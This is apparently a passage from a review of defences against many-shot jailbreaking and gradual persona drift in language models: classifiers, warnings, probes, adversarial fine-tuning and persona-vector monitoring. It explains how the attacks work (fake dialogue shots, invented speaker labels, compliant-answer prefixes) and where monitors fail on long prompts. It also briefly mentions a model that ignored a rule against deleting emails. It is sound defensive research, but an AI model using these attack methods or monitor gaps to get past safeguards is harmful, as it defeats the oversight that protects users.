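Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recognise the rules. It reads each user message and copies any rule into a list, which the software then attaches to the summary. This kept between 90% and 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the rule, the share of answers that obeyed it rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the small model only adds to the list, so a developer would need some way to remove rules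 that the user has withdrawn.

A list of rules can become too long for the space available. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the software check before each call to the model that every active rule fits, and stop if one doesn't. In 48 simulated cases with too little room, software that reinserted the active rules without this check carried on with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, it stopped in all 25 of those cases. His fuller design, ControlCapsule (SafeContext in an earlier version), also records where each rule came from and which objects it governs, but he doesn't claim it works better than reinserting exact copies of the rules and running the check.

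Keeping a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the 13 inboxes showed. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends also enforcing the rule in the tool for actions that software can recognise, such as deleting an email. The tool then blocks every deletion until the user approves it, regardless of what the summary contains or which persona the model has adopted.

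## Classifying and rewriting many-shot prompts before the model reads them

A filter acts on text before the model reads it, whereas compaction shortens a context the model has already read. Filtering suits many-shot jailbreaking because the attacker usually sends all the shots in one message, so software can examine them together.

The main part of a filter is a classifier, a program that reads a prompt or a whole conversation and scores how likely it is to be an attack. It may be a language model fine-tuned for this job or a much simpler statistical model. The developer sets a threshold, and any prompt that scores below it goes to the chat model unchanged. If a prompt scores higher, the software can block it, strip out the suspicious part, or add a warning and pass it on. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless prompts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025)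 tested one form of stripping, removing speaker labels from the user's text, together with fine-tuning.

### Looking for the pattern or for the content

Some classifiers look for the many-shot structure itself. Anil and colleagues expected developers to watch for repeated speaker labels, so they also tried other layouts, which seemed to work even better. These classifiers therefore have to recognise the structure in any layout. They don't need a list of forbidden subjects, so they could also catch Anil and colleagues' prompts made of insults or personality questions.

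A content classifier could easily miss those prompts because no single answer in them is dangerous. The classifier works better when the danger lies in particular information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and can then flag a prompt with one shot as readily as one with 300.

Both kinds can mistake legitimate prompts for attacks. A company that wants its emails sorted may send the model 300 sorted examples, which is the form a pattern classifier looks for. A moderation team may send correctly labelled examples of abusive messages, which could set off both kinds.

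### Adding a warning

The best-known rewriting defence comes from Anil and colleagues, who tested it on Claude 2.0. Their software put a paragraph before the prompt to tell the model that the coming question might be a trick but might also be harmless, that it should reflect before answering, and that it was free to refuse. The software also added a sentence after the question, telling the model to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles.

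They compared this with an existing method called In-Context Defense, which put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the prompt. When 205-shot prompts asked for help with deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts, down to 8 shots.

In a public summary, Anil and colleagues attribute the fall from 61% to 2% to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". But the experiment in their paper had no classifier, and the software added the warnings to every prompt. They also didn't measure how the warnings affected harmless requests. The 2% therefore shows how well a warning can work when it is added, not how well a complete filter would work.

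We can roughly convert these results into evidence by treating each success rate as the probability of the unwanted persona. Going from 61% to 2% divides the odds by about 77, which is 4.3 units of evidence for the Assistant. The 20 refusals together supplied only about 0.3 units. The conversion is crude because each rate averages over many requests, but the contrast is large. A plain sum of evidence doesn't explain it, because 20 refusals of harmful questions should be strong evidence for the Assistant.

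Position may explain part of the difference. The refusals came before all the shots, so they would have lost the most influence if text matters less as more text follows it, whereas one of the warnings came last. The warnings may also have made each shot weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves, because a fake dialogue written to trick the model reveals more about the person who wrote it than about the assistant in it. This would help explain why the warnings still worked at 205 shots, since a fixed amount of counter-evidence should be outweighed as shots accumulate. Anil and colleagues didn't test the two warnings separately, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

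Later work suggests that refusals can help if they come at the end of the prompt. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one harmful question and its refusal after the user's request. They tested this method, SafeEnd, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against many-shot jailbreaking and three other attacks that work through the context. They report that it substantially reduced the attacks' success and preserved performance on ordinary and long-context tasks.

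Chen and colleagues also plotted the two smaller models' activations at the end of a fixed harmful request, using two dimensions chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. With one shot, the request lay among the harmful ones. As the number of shots rose to 16, it moved steadily to the harmless side. This fits a gradual build-up of evidence, but the evidence may concern the request rather than the assistant. The shots may be making a harmful request look ordinary, in which case the model need not have adopted a harmful persona.

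Their explanation is that reading harmful examples has nearly the same effect as a small amount of training on them, and that the refusal at the end acts like training in the opposite direction. The mathematics is less convincing than the plots. Their formula for the shift in activations averages over the shots instead of summing them, so it doesn't explain why more shots make the attack stronger. They also describe the refusal as moving the activations of the tokens in the user's request back to the harmful side. But in models like Llama, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the refusal must work through the tokens that come after it.

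Software can also choose the added examples to suit the attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes searching a library of safe examples for those most relevant to the incoming prompt. With four of them in the context, the average success rate of simulated attacks on Llama 3.1, Qwen and Mistral models fell below 10%. The search could find a few examples written for a new attack even in a library of 50,000, so a developer could respond to the attack by adding examples, without any retraining.

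### Learning new attacks from a few examples

A classifier trained on old attacks may miss new ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a defender could adapt to new attacks. They used six families of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, and gave the defender as few as one successful example from each. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations for each family that kept the example's style but made different harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a prompt classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts.

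With one example from each attack family, the success rate of new attacks from the same families fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the attacks, which in many-shot jailbreaking meant more shots, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped.

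The results are averages over all families, so they don't show how well the method works on many-shot prompts alone. Many-shot jailbreaking never succeeded against GPT-4o, one of the three chat models, even without the new training. The comparison with text-matching rules written by a language model may be more useful. These rules also did very well on the original attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. A many-shot detector that relies on surface features would probably have the same weakness.

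Rapid response only works if someone notices the first successful attack, which may be harder with very long prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that one kind of monitor missed some attacks because they approached or reached the context limit of Mistral, the model it relied on. That monitor also did worse overall than a detector that kept learning as the attacks changed.

### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

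A classifier that sees only the prompt has to guess how the chat model will respond, while a transcript classifier also reads the reply. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to prevent just one kind of misconduct, helping a user make a bomb. They considered a classifier broken if it had to refuse more than 5% of ordinary requests in order to stop every successful attack. None of the classifiers they tested met this demanding standard. Their own transcript classifier did best, but it missed one of 321 known attacks and had no adjustable threshold that they could lower to catch it.

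Anthropic has since built and deployed larger systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. Language models used it to generate training examples, including long-context attacks, for two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Sharma and colleagues say the reply classifier is the one that mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. This makes sense because instructions for making a weapon look the same however many shots came before them.

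In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On real traffic, the system with classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of requests, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the next generation of constitutional classifiers. An exchange classifier first reads the prompt, then judges each part of the reply together with everything that came before it. Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they next tried a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the activations the chat model has already produced. The probe passes about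 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
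| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, which is an impressive reduction. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

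The failure rates are based on very few failures. People paid to attack the final system found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect between three and four, so luck could account for much of the difference. More importantly for drift, these classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from the results about many-shot prompts that make the assistant cruel or dishonest.

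### Probes and long prompts

A probe needs the chat model's activations, so it can't stop the model from reading the prompt, but it can flag the prompt before the model starts its reply. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

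A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose that a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 10 per token, while the other tokens in the prompt score zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 5, but in one of 50,000 it is 0.01. A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues' solution was to use the highest score instead of an average:

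score = sum over h of max over j of (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each v_h is a learned direction. The highest score stays at 10 however much harmless text surrounds the passage. Using the highest score worked better on long prompts without training on them directly, which would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. It's less clear how well this suits many-shot prompts, where the danger comes from repetition and there may be no single passage that stands out.

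Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, running the larger model only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. They say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, use a different internal signal, attention. They run the prompt through Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, together with a system prompt telling it to refuse attempts to override its instructions. A simple classifier then labels the prompt based on how Phi-2's attention is spread over that system prompt when it produces its first token. The idea is that an attack changes how the model attends to its instructions, even if the attack's wording is new.

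The method had an F1 score of 0.86 on both known and newly generated attacks when its threshold was set so that more than 99% of its alarms were correct. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, so the method would have caught about three quarters of the attacks. A classifier based on the meaning of the text scored 0.85 on the known attacks but only 0.67 on the new ones. GPT-4 with safety training scored 0.99 on the known attacks and 0.97 on the new ones, but it is a far larger model.

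The main limitation for many-shot prompts is that Siska and Sankaran considered only inputs of up to 8,500 tokens, while Anil and colleagues' attacks reached nearly 70,000. The harmless prompts in the final test came from a set of ordinary questions, so the test doesn't show whether long harmless prompts would set off the detector. That seems possible, since Li and colleagues saw attention to the system prompt fall as an ordinary conversation grew longer.

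### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare in most services, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but also flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, of which the classifier catches 99. It also flags about 5,000 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

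This is Bayes' theorem again. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 0.99 / 0.005 = 198 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless prompt, so the odds after an alarm are 198 to 9,999, or about 1 to 50. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last 1% of attacks:

| Harmless prompts flagged | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are correct |
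|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to AttentionDefense's published results. Over 99% of its alarms were correct in a test with 269 known attacks and 2,000 harmless prompts, so about 12% of the prompts were attacks. At that precision, the detector would have flagged about 2 of the harmless prompts, or 0.1%. If the same rates held when 1 prompt in 10,000 was an attack, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

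A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers like the one in the example made independent errors, 80% of the prompts flagged by both would be attacks. But real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

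### What this means for legitimate many-shot prompts

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate among people who use many-shot prompts. Suppose 1 harmless prompt in 1,000 is a many-shot prompt, and a pattern classifier flags half of these and no other harmless prompts. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.05%, but people who rely on many-shot prompts have half of them blocked. Tests on ordinary chat messages wouldn't reveal this. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately on long prompts full of harmless examples, including ones that contain unpleasant material for a good reason.

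How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the software does next. Blocking stops the user's work, and stripping may remove examples the model needs to learn the task. A warning lets the user carry on, so a developer can justify adding one even if only 2% of alarms are correct. Anil and colleagues left open whether their warning could make the model too cautious or weaken its learning from harmless examples, but it is otherwise the easiest of these defences to try. Where one successful attack could be disastrous, a developer may reasonably choose to block and accept more false alarms.

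### Filters in the Bayesian account

Blocking a prompt removes its evidence before the model updates on it, so, like deletion, it works even if the model is merely copying. Stripping gives partial protection in the same way, by reducing the number of shots the model reads. But blocking doesn't make the model more resistant. If the classifier misses a prompt with 200 shots, all 200 have their usual effect.

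A warning, like a reminder, adds counter-evidence but leaves the shots in the context. Stopping a reply partway through also leaves them in the context, so the software should delete the flagged exchange as well.

### Why gradual drift gets through

No message in Lu and colleagues' conversation about AI consciousness was an attack, and many people ask such questions sincerely. A filter that classified each message separately would have had nothing to block.

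Suppose a certain kind of message is 1.5 times as common in conversations that drift as in those that don't. If 1 conversation in 10,000 drifts, one such message raises the odds only to about 1 in 6,700. A threshold low enough to flag that message would also flag a huge number of conversations that don't drift. If the messages were independent, 23 of them would multiply the odds by about 11,000, so a classifier that read the whole conversation could in principle detect the build-up.

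Exchange classifiers do read the whole conversation, but their developers trained them to detect harmful content rather than gradual drift. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe so that it could treat the start of a conversation as harmless even when the end is harmful. This is sensible for a system that must not interrupt people before anything dangerous appears, but the useful time to act on gradual drift is while each message still looks normal. An unhealthy conversation about someone's family may never contain any forbidden information, so a classifier for weapons instructions would have nothing to flag, even at the end.

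Drift may also come from something other than the user's messages. Ding and colleagues found that ordinary coding transcripts shifted models' answers, and Wan and colleagues' agents began repeating their own earlier replies. Compaction can remove a rule without adding any suspicious text. Detecting these changes requires monitoring the assistant's own behaviour or internal state, for example with probes for persona traits.

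## Training models to resist examples in the context

Training can reduce drift even when no filter has flagged anything. Because the protection is in the model's weights, it takes up no room in the context and compaction can't remove it. On the Bayesian account, training could lower the prior odds of the unwanted persona or weaken the evidence from each example. Weakening the evidence would protect better against very long prompts.

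Raising the prior probability of the Assistant and changing how much weight a model gives each example probably require different training data. Rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests does the first. To do the second, developers probably have to put the examples themselves into the training data. For instance, if a model trains on many transcripts in which an assistant insults 30 users and then answers the 31st politely, a run of insults stops predicting another insult.

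### What the intercept and slope can show

Anil and colleagues used the intercept and slope of their power law to distinguish two effects of training. They interpreted the intercept as how likely the model is to misbehave without examples, so training that raises only the intercept would have changed this prior. They interpreted the slope as how fast the model learns from examples, so training that flattens it would have changed how much evidence the model takes from each one.

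The power law shows what each change costs an attacker. If its floor is zero, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-probability down to a level L is

n = (C / L)^(1/s)

With a slope of s = 0.2, doubling C multiplies the number of shots by 2⁵, or 32. Halving s squares the number, so an attack that needed 30 shots would need 900. A higher intercept may therefore be enough for a model with a short context, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. But an attacker may be able to lower the intercept again. In their tests, adding the opening words of a compliant answer to every shot made the attack more successful at all lengths. A trick like this would cancel the factor of 32 if it halved C.

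It is harder to get from the plot to the mechanism. In the earlier invented example, a plain sum of evidence gives these values for the negative log-probability of the unwanted persona:

| Change made by training | After 5 shots | After 10 shots | Fall | Slope on the logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.18 | 5.16 | 2.02 | 0.48 |
| Prior odds 100 times smaller | 11.79 | 9.76 | 2.03 | 0.27 |
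| Evidence per shot halved | 8.20 | 7.18 | 1.01 | 0.19 |

The smaller prior flattens the slope from 0.48 to 0.27, although each shot provides exactly as much evidence as before. So a flatter slope on this kind of plot doesn't prove that training has weakened the evidence from each shot. The absolute drop from 5 to 10 shots distinguishes a smaller prior from weaker evidence much better, at least while the unwanted persona is still improbable.

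The measure also tracks the probability of one particular written reply, so after training a model could assign that wording a low probability and still comply in other words. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training reinforces the ones that score well, can make the model's predictions more or less concentrated, which changes the probability of any fixed text. Anil and colleagues checked for this by varying the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the predictions. Changing the temperature moved the intercept only a little compared with the rise they saw during reinforcement learning.

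### Training that raised only the intercept

Ordinary safety training mainly changed the intercept, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could still learn unsafe behaviour from examples. Anil and colleagues then tried training aimed directly at many-shot jailbreaking.

The prompts for supervised fine-tuning contained between 1 and 10 shots. The questions in the shots, their answers and the final question could each be harmful or benign, which gave eight combinations. The final answer was always benign, so the model learned to behave well whatever came before. Training used up to about 1.07 billion tokens, and the model was then tested with up to 30 shots.

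As training went on, harmful replies became less likely without examples, but the slope barely changed, so further examples of misconduct still made them more likely. Benign examples stopped making benign answers more likely, which Anil and colleagues attribute to the model having already learned what benign answers look like. A flat slope can therefore mean either that a model resists the examples or that it has nothing left to learn from them.

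The reinforcement-learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, starting from a stage before ordinary reinforcement learning, when many-shot attacks could still work on it. Attacks of up to 10 shots replaced the usual prompts for teaching harmlessness, and a second model gave low scores to harmful replies. The intercept rose again and the slope stayed the same. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to attacks made no qualitative difference, and neither form of training significantly raised the floor of the power law.

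These results look like a change of prior, but they fit the equation only loosely. Parallel lines on a logarithmic plot mean that training multiplied the negative log-probability by the same factor at every number of shots, whereas a smaller prior would add a constant. In this experiment, the plotted values for harmful replies to harmful requests were roughly between 250 and 330, because each is a sum over every token of a long reply. The two effects are hard to tell apart over such a narrow range. Adding 50 to a value of 250, for example, would flatten the slope by only about a sixth.

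If training changed only the prior, a long enough prompt would still succeed. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that some long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a model is capable of, if the model does Bayesian inference over its context. They don't rule out that a different kind of training could flatten the slope, but they expect this to be hard without side effects.

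### Training that flattened the slope

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also co-wrote the earlier study, report such a change in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose context they give as 8,192 tokens, on about 4,000 examples. In the attack prompts, a fake assistant answered harmful questions or insulted users, and then the real assistant refused or answered politely. These prompts had 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults. The other examples were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's usual manner, and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve its ability to learn from examples. They trained the model to produce only the final reply, so it learned what should follow the misconduct without being trained to misbehave.

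They combined this with stripping user messages of role tags, the special tokens that mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. An attacker then has to invent substitutes, such as the word "Assistant" in brackets. Half of the attack prompts in training used invented tags and half used the real ones.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested harmful requests from three collections, only the first of which supplied training data, and also insults. They held the test items back from training. A negative slope means that extra shots made the harmful reply more likely:

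| Test | Slope with role tags removed | Slope after fine-tuning | Slope with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first collection | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second collection | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third collection | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Removing the tags made the slopes on harmful requests significantly flatter than the original model's, but the slope on insults was −0.013 both before and after. Fine-tuning flattened all four slopes further. Only the first collection kept a clear downward slope, and in the other three tests extra shots no longer made the harmful reply more likely. In those three tests, fine-tuning flattened the slopes but left the intercepts within 0.03 of their values after the tags were removed, which is the reverse of the pattern in the Claude models.

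Two other language models also judged whether the model's actual replies were appropriate. The prompts had 48 shots, except in the third collection, where only 28 fitted. These are the averages of the two judges:

| Test | Original model | Role tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first collection | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
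| Harmful requests, third collection | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Fine-tuning made nearly all replies appropriate in every test. Removing the tags worked just as well against harmful requests, but the model still insulted users most of the time. The original model was also much easier to push into insults, which appeared in about 42% of its replies after only 4 shots.

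I would not rely on tag removal for longer attacks. Anil and colleagues found that unfamiliar speaker labels seemed to help the attacker, and their measurements of activations suggest why such labels can work. They took the average difference between a model's activations at the user's label and at the assistant's, then replaced the labels with "banana" and "orange". Within the first few exchanges, the activations at these words began to line up with the roles they stood for. This happened even when the conversation began with the assistant's turn, which was unusual for the model. A model can evidently infer which label means "assistant" from the conversation, and a long prompt provides plenty of text for that inference.

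The fine-tuned model would probably also fail with enough shots. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from the judged replies in the first collection that failures begin when the harmful reply's average negative log-probability per token falls to about 1. They extended the fine-tuned model's line to that point and projected that the model would start to fail at about 256 shots, which would take around 32,000 tokens, or four times its context window.

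The projection is rough. The paper's rounded slopes and intercepts put the crossing at about 210 shots with invented tags and 550 with real ones, and even the lower figure is more than four times the number tested. The projection is reassuring for this model, which can't read a prompt that long, but 256 shots would fill only a small part of the context of a model that accepts hundreds of thousands of tokens.

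### Why the results differ

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had filled the context window, Llama would have trained on about 33 million tokens. Anil and colleagues used more than 30 times as many.

A more important difference is prompt length. The Llama model was trained on attacks at least as long as nearly all those in the test, so its flat slopes show resistance within that range. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, but they saw the same slope throughout. If their training had taught resistance that ran out after 10 shots, the line should have been flat up to that point and then bent downwards.

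Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that their slopes could turn downwards beyond the lengths they could test. They think this unlikely because the earlier study found no change in slope as the number of shots rose into the hundreds. This is weak evidence, since the models in that study had never been trained on such attacks, and a trained model's slope could still change beyond the lengths covered in its training.

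*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies a different kind of attack, in which software searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. Producing long strings for training takes a lot of memory and time, and the paper argues from theory and experiments that training on short ones helps models resist longer ones. Its theory uses a much simplified transformer that learns from examples, and lets the attacker alter the last few of them. In a many-shot prompt, by contrast, every added shot is a readable example of misconduct. The result makes it more plausible that resistance could extend past the trained length, but the Claude experiments are more directly relevant and suggest that it does not.

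The models also differed before this training. With no shots, the original Llama model already gave appropriate replies at least 92% of the time, so training had little room to improve its no-shot behaviour. The Claude model in the reinforcement-learning experiment hadn't finished its safety training, and learning to refuse plain requests may have accounted for much of its improvement. Size could also matter, because larger Claude models had steeper slopes and Llama 3.1 8B is small. Neither study varied these factors separately.

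The choice of measure may have made the disagreement look bigger than it was. Both studies plotted the negative log-probability of harmful replies, but one summed it over the whole reply and the other averaged it per token. For replies of similar length, that shouldn't change the slope on a logarithmic plot much. But the Llama study also checked what the model wrote, and those results could differ from what the slope suggested. With the tags removed, the slope in the first collection was still −0.022, yet 99% of the replies were appropriate. The Claude models trained on attacks may likewise have refused everything at 30 shots, even though their slopes hadn't changed. The log-probabilities that Anil and colleagues report for these models aren't enough to determine whether they did.

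A developer could resolve much of the disagreement by training copies of one long-context model on attacks of up to 10, 50 and 250 shots, then testing them all at 500 shots, judging the replies as well as measuring the slopes. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence supports training on attacks as long as those a model is likely to face, but it doesn't show that such training protects against longer ones.

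Later studies of other models also give mixed results. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made the model more resistant to prompts with 512 harmful shots but more vulnerable to prompts with 512 safe ones. A simple version of the persona account doesn't predict the added vulnerability, because safe shots contain no examples of misconduct. They might still be evidence that the assistant answers whatever it is asked, or the length of the prompt alone may weaken the effect of the model's training. Either way, a model trained to resist harmful examples could remain vulnerable to a long series of harmless ones.

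*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse requests and up to 25% on another. Longer attacks generally worked better, so the models still learned somewhat from the examples. Giving a model more computation for reasoning didn't always help. In a test of rule-following, attacks at first succeeded more often as computation increased. These models differ from older ones in both training and reasoning, so the results can't isolate the effect of training.

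### Keeping useful in-context learning

The main objection to this kind of training is that it could make a model safer but much less useful, by also stopping it learning from good examples. This is a risk because Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law for harmless tasks as for jailbreaks.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this damage with a parity task. Each example gave a string of 16 ones and zeros, followed by 16 matching labels of "odds" and "evens". The prompt contained between 1 and 64 examples but didn't explain the rule, so the model could only learn it from the examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original, which is good evidence that it could still learn a new task in context. However, the training data had included number-sequence puzzles to prevent this damage, and these also put all the examples in the user's message, so the parity task wasn't a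 completely new kind of test.

They also checked whether fine-tuning had made the model refuse too much. OR-Bench contains requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that sound dangerous. On 200 of each, the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and no fewer of the ones it should refuse. Its performance was unchanged on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model scores open-ended conversations.

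Fine-tuning affected the model's style in long, harmless conversations. When the judges compared replies side by side, they preferred the original model's. In the examples Ackerman and Panickssery give, the original answered a question about preventing diabetes with a list of steps, while the fine-tuned model wrote a short paragraph. When the judges rated each reply separately, the differences were not statistically significant. In the result least favourable to the fine-tuned model, one judge found 69% of its replies appropriate, compared with 78% of the original's. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

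The tests suggest that training can, at least in part, make a model resist examples of misconduct while still learning tasks from other examples. In the recoveries used for training, the Assistant often speaks after a transcript of misconduct, so the model learns that such transcripts are consistent with the Assistant too. They then become weaker evidence for the unwanted persona. Parity examples have nothing to do with character, so they remain useful for learning the task. Nobody has shown that this happened inside Llama, which may simply have learned to refuse after certain kinds of prompt. The flat slopes on harmful requests from two collections that weren't in the training data make this alternative explanation somewhat less likely.

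Authorship could also determine which examples a model resists. A model that tracked who wrote the fake assistant's lines could discount them as evidence about its own character and still learn tasks from examples that the user supplies openly.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to provide this information through the model's activations. They tested one vector associated with the model recognising its own writing and two that captured the difference between user and assistant turns. They added these at various layers and strengths, both while the model read the context and while it wrote. Every version either had too little effect on the jailbreak or also disrupted the model's ordinary use of the context.

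The steering might have failed because the model had never learned what the added vectors meant. Later experiments therefore included vectors in the fine-tuning, using the original three, random vectors, and vectors learned during training. None reliably beat fine-tuning alone. Another experiment first taught the model to use the vectors by giving it random tokens marked as the user's or the assistant's and asking it to repeat only the assistant's. The model learned this perfectly, but the skill didn't carry over to refusing after a many-shot attack. The model seems to need to learn both how to read a label of authorship and that the label should affect how far it imitates the text.

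One variation came closer to teaching this. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's later replies, expecting this to help it separate the fake speaker more sharply from the real one. The slopes became much flatter, and the other tests looked good. But the method trained the model to produce misconduct, even if only in the fake assistant's voice, and they judged it too dangerous to continue. Their caution seems reasonable to me, since the method would depend on the model never confusing the two speakers.

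The right behaviour isn't always obvious. A novelist may supply 30 lines of a villain's dialogue and ask for another, and a comedian may want more insults in the style of the ones provided. A model that ignored examples of bad conduct would do these jobs badly. A selective change would have to let the examples influence the requested text but not how the Assistant treats the user. The parity task can't test this distinction, and neither can OR-Bench, whose requests come without a long run of examples.

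### Training for stable behaviour over many turns

Many-shot training uses blatant examples of misconduct, but a conversation that drifts gradually may contain none. Training a model to resist gradual drift therefore requires long conversations in which the pressure comes from the other speaker or from the model's own earlier replies.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train a model to keep an assigned human character throughout a dialogue. The model writes one message at a time, after reading everything both speakers have said so far. Another language model then scores the message for consistency from 0 to 1, so the method needs no human ratings. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring messages more likely. This training reduced inconsistency significantly more than supervised fine-tuning or prompting the model with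 the character.

Part of the advantage may come from the text the model practises on. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it learns from transcripts written by others, so it rarely has to continue after its own small mistakes. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, each reply becomes part of the context for the next. If the model begins to slip, it practises continuing from there, and the next score reflects whether it has recovered.

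The method can score a message against the character's description, against the speaker's earlier messages, or by the character's answers to questions, and the choice matters a lot for drift. Scoring against earlier messages is risky because a model that has already drifted can earn a high score by continuing in the same way. Robinette and colleagues found that models tend to do this anyway, following an instruction less often when their earlier replies had broken it. Scoring against the original description rewards the model for returning to it, which should give the system prompt more influence relative to later messages.

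Such training could help with problems like the one Leins and colleagues studied, where simulated students with ADHD gradually stopped showing symptoms. It is less clear how well it would protect the Assistant. A simulated student can be checked against a written description, but much of the Assistant's character is only implicit in its training. A developer would have to write down which changes count as drift, including slow ones like Qwen's shift in the conversation about AI consciousness, and the scoring model would have to recognise them turn by turn. A model that has learned to keep any character its system prompt describes may also be harder to move away from a harmful one.

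Other training methods target particular causes, such as Wan and colleagues' method for agents that copy their own replies. Developers can also add a persona vector to the activations during training, so that training does less to push the model itself toward the unwanted trait.

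## Monitoring drift with persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Gradual drift is hard to notice in a model's replies because each reply looks reasonable after the one before. Developers can instead monitor the model's activations, which may shift before the replies become harmful. They pick a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, and software measures how far each reply's activations lie along it. This requires access to the model's internals, so customers who only receive text can't do it.

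A persona vector is the direction for a single trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to Lu and colleagues, Chen's team used it to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up, and to detect when further training had changed a model's character.

### Making a persona vector

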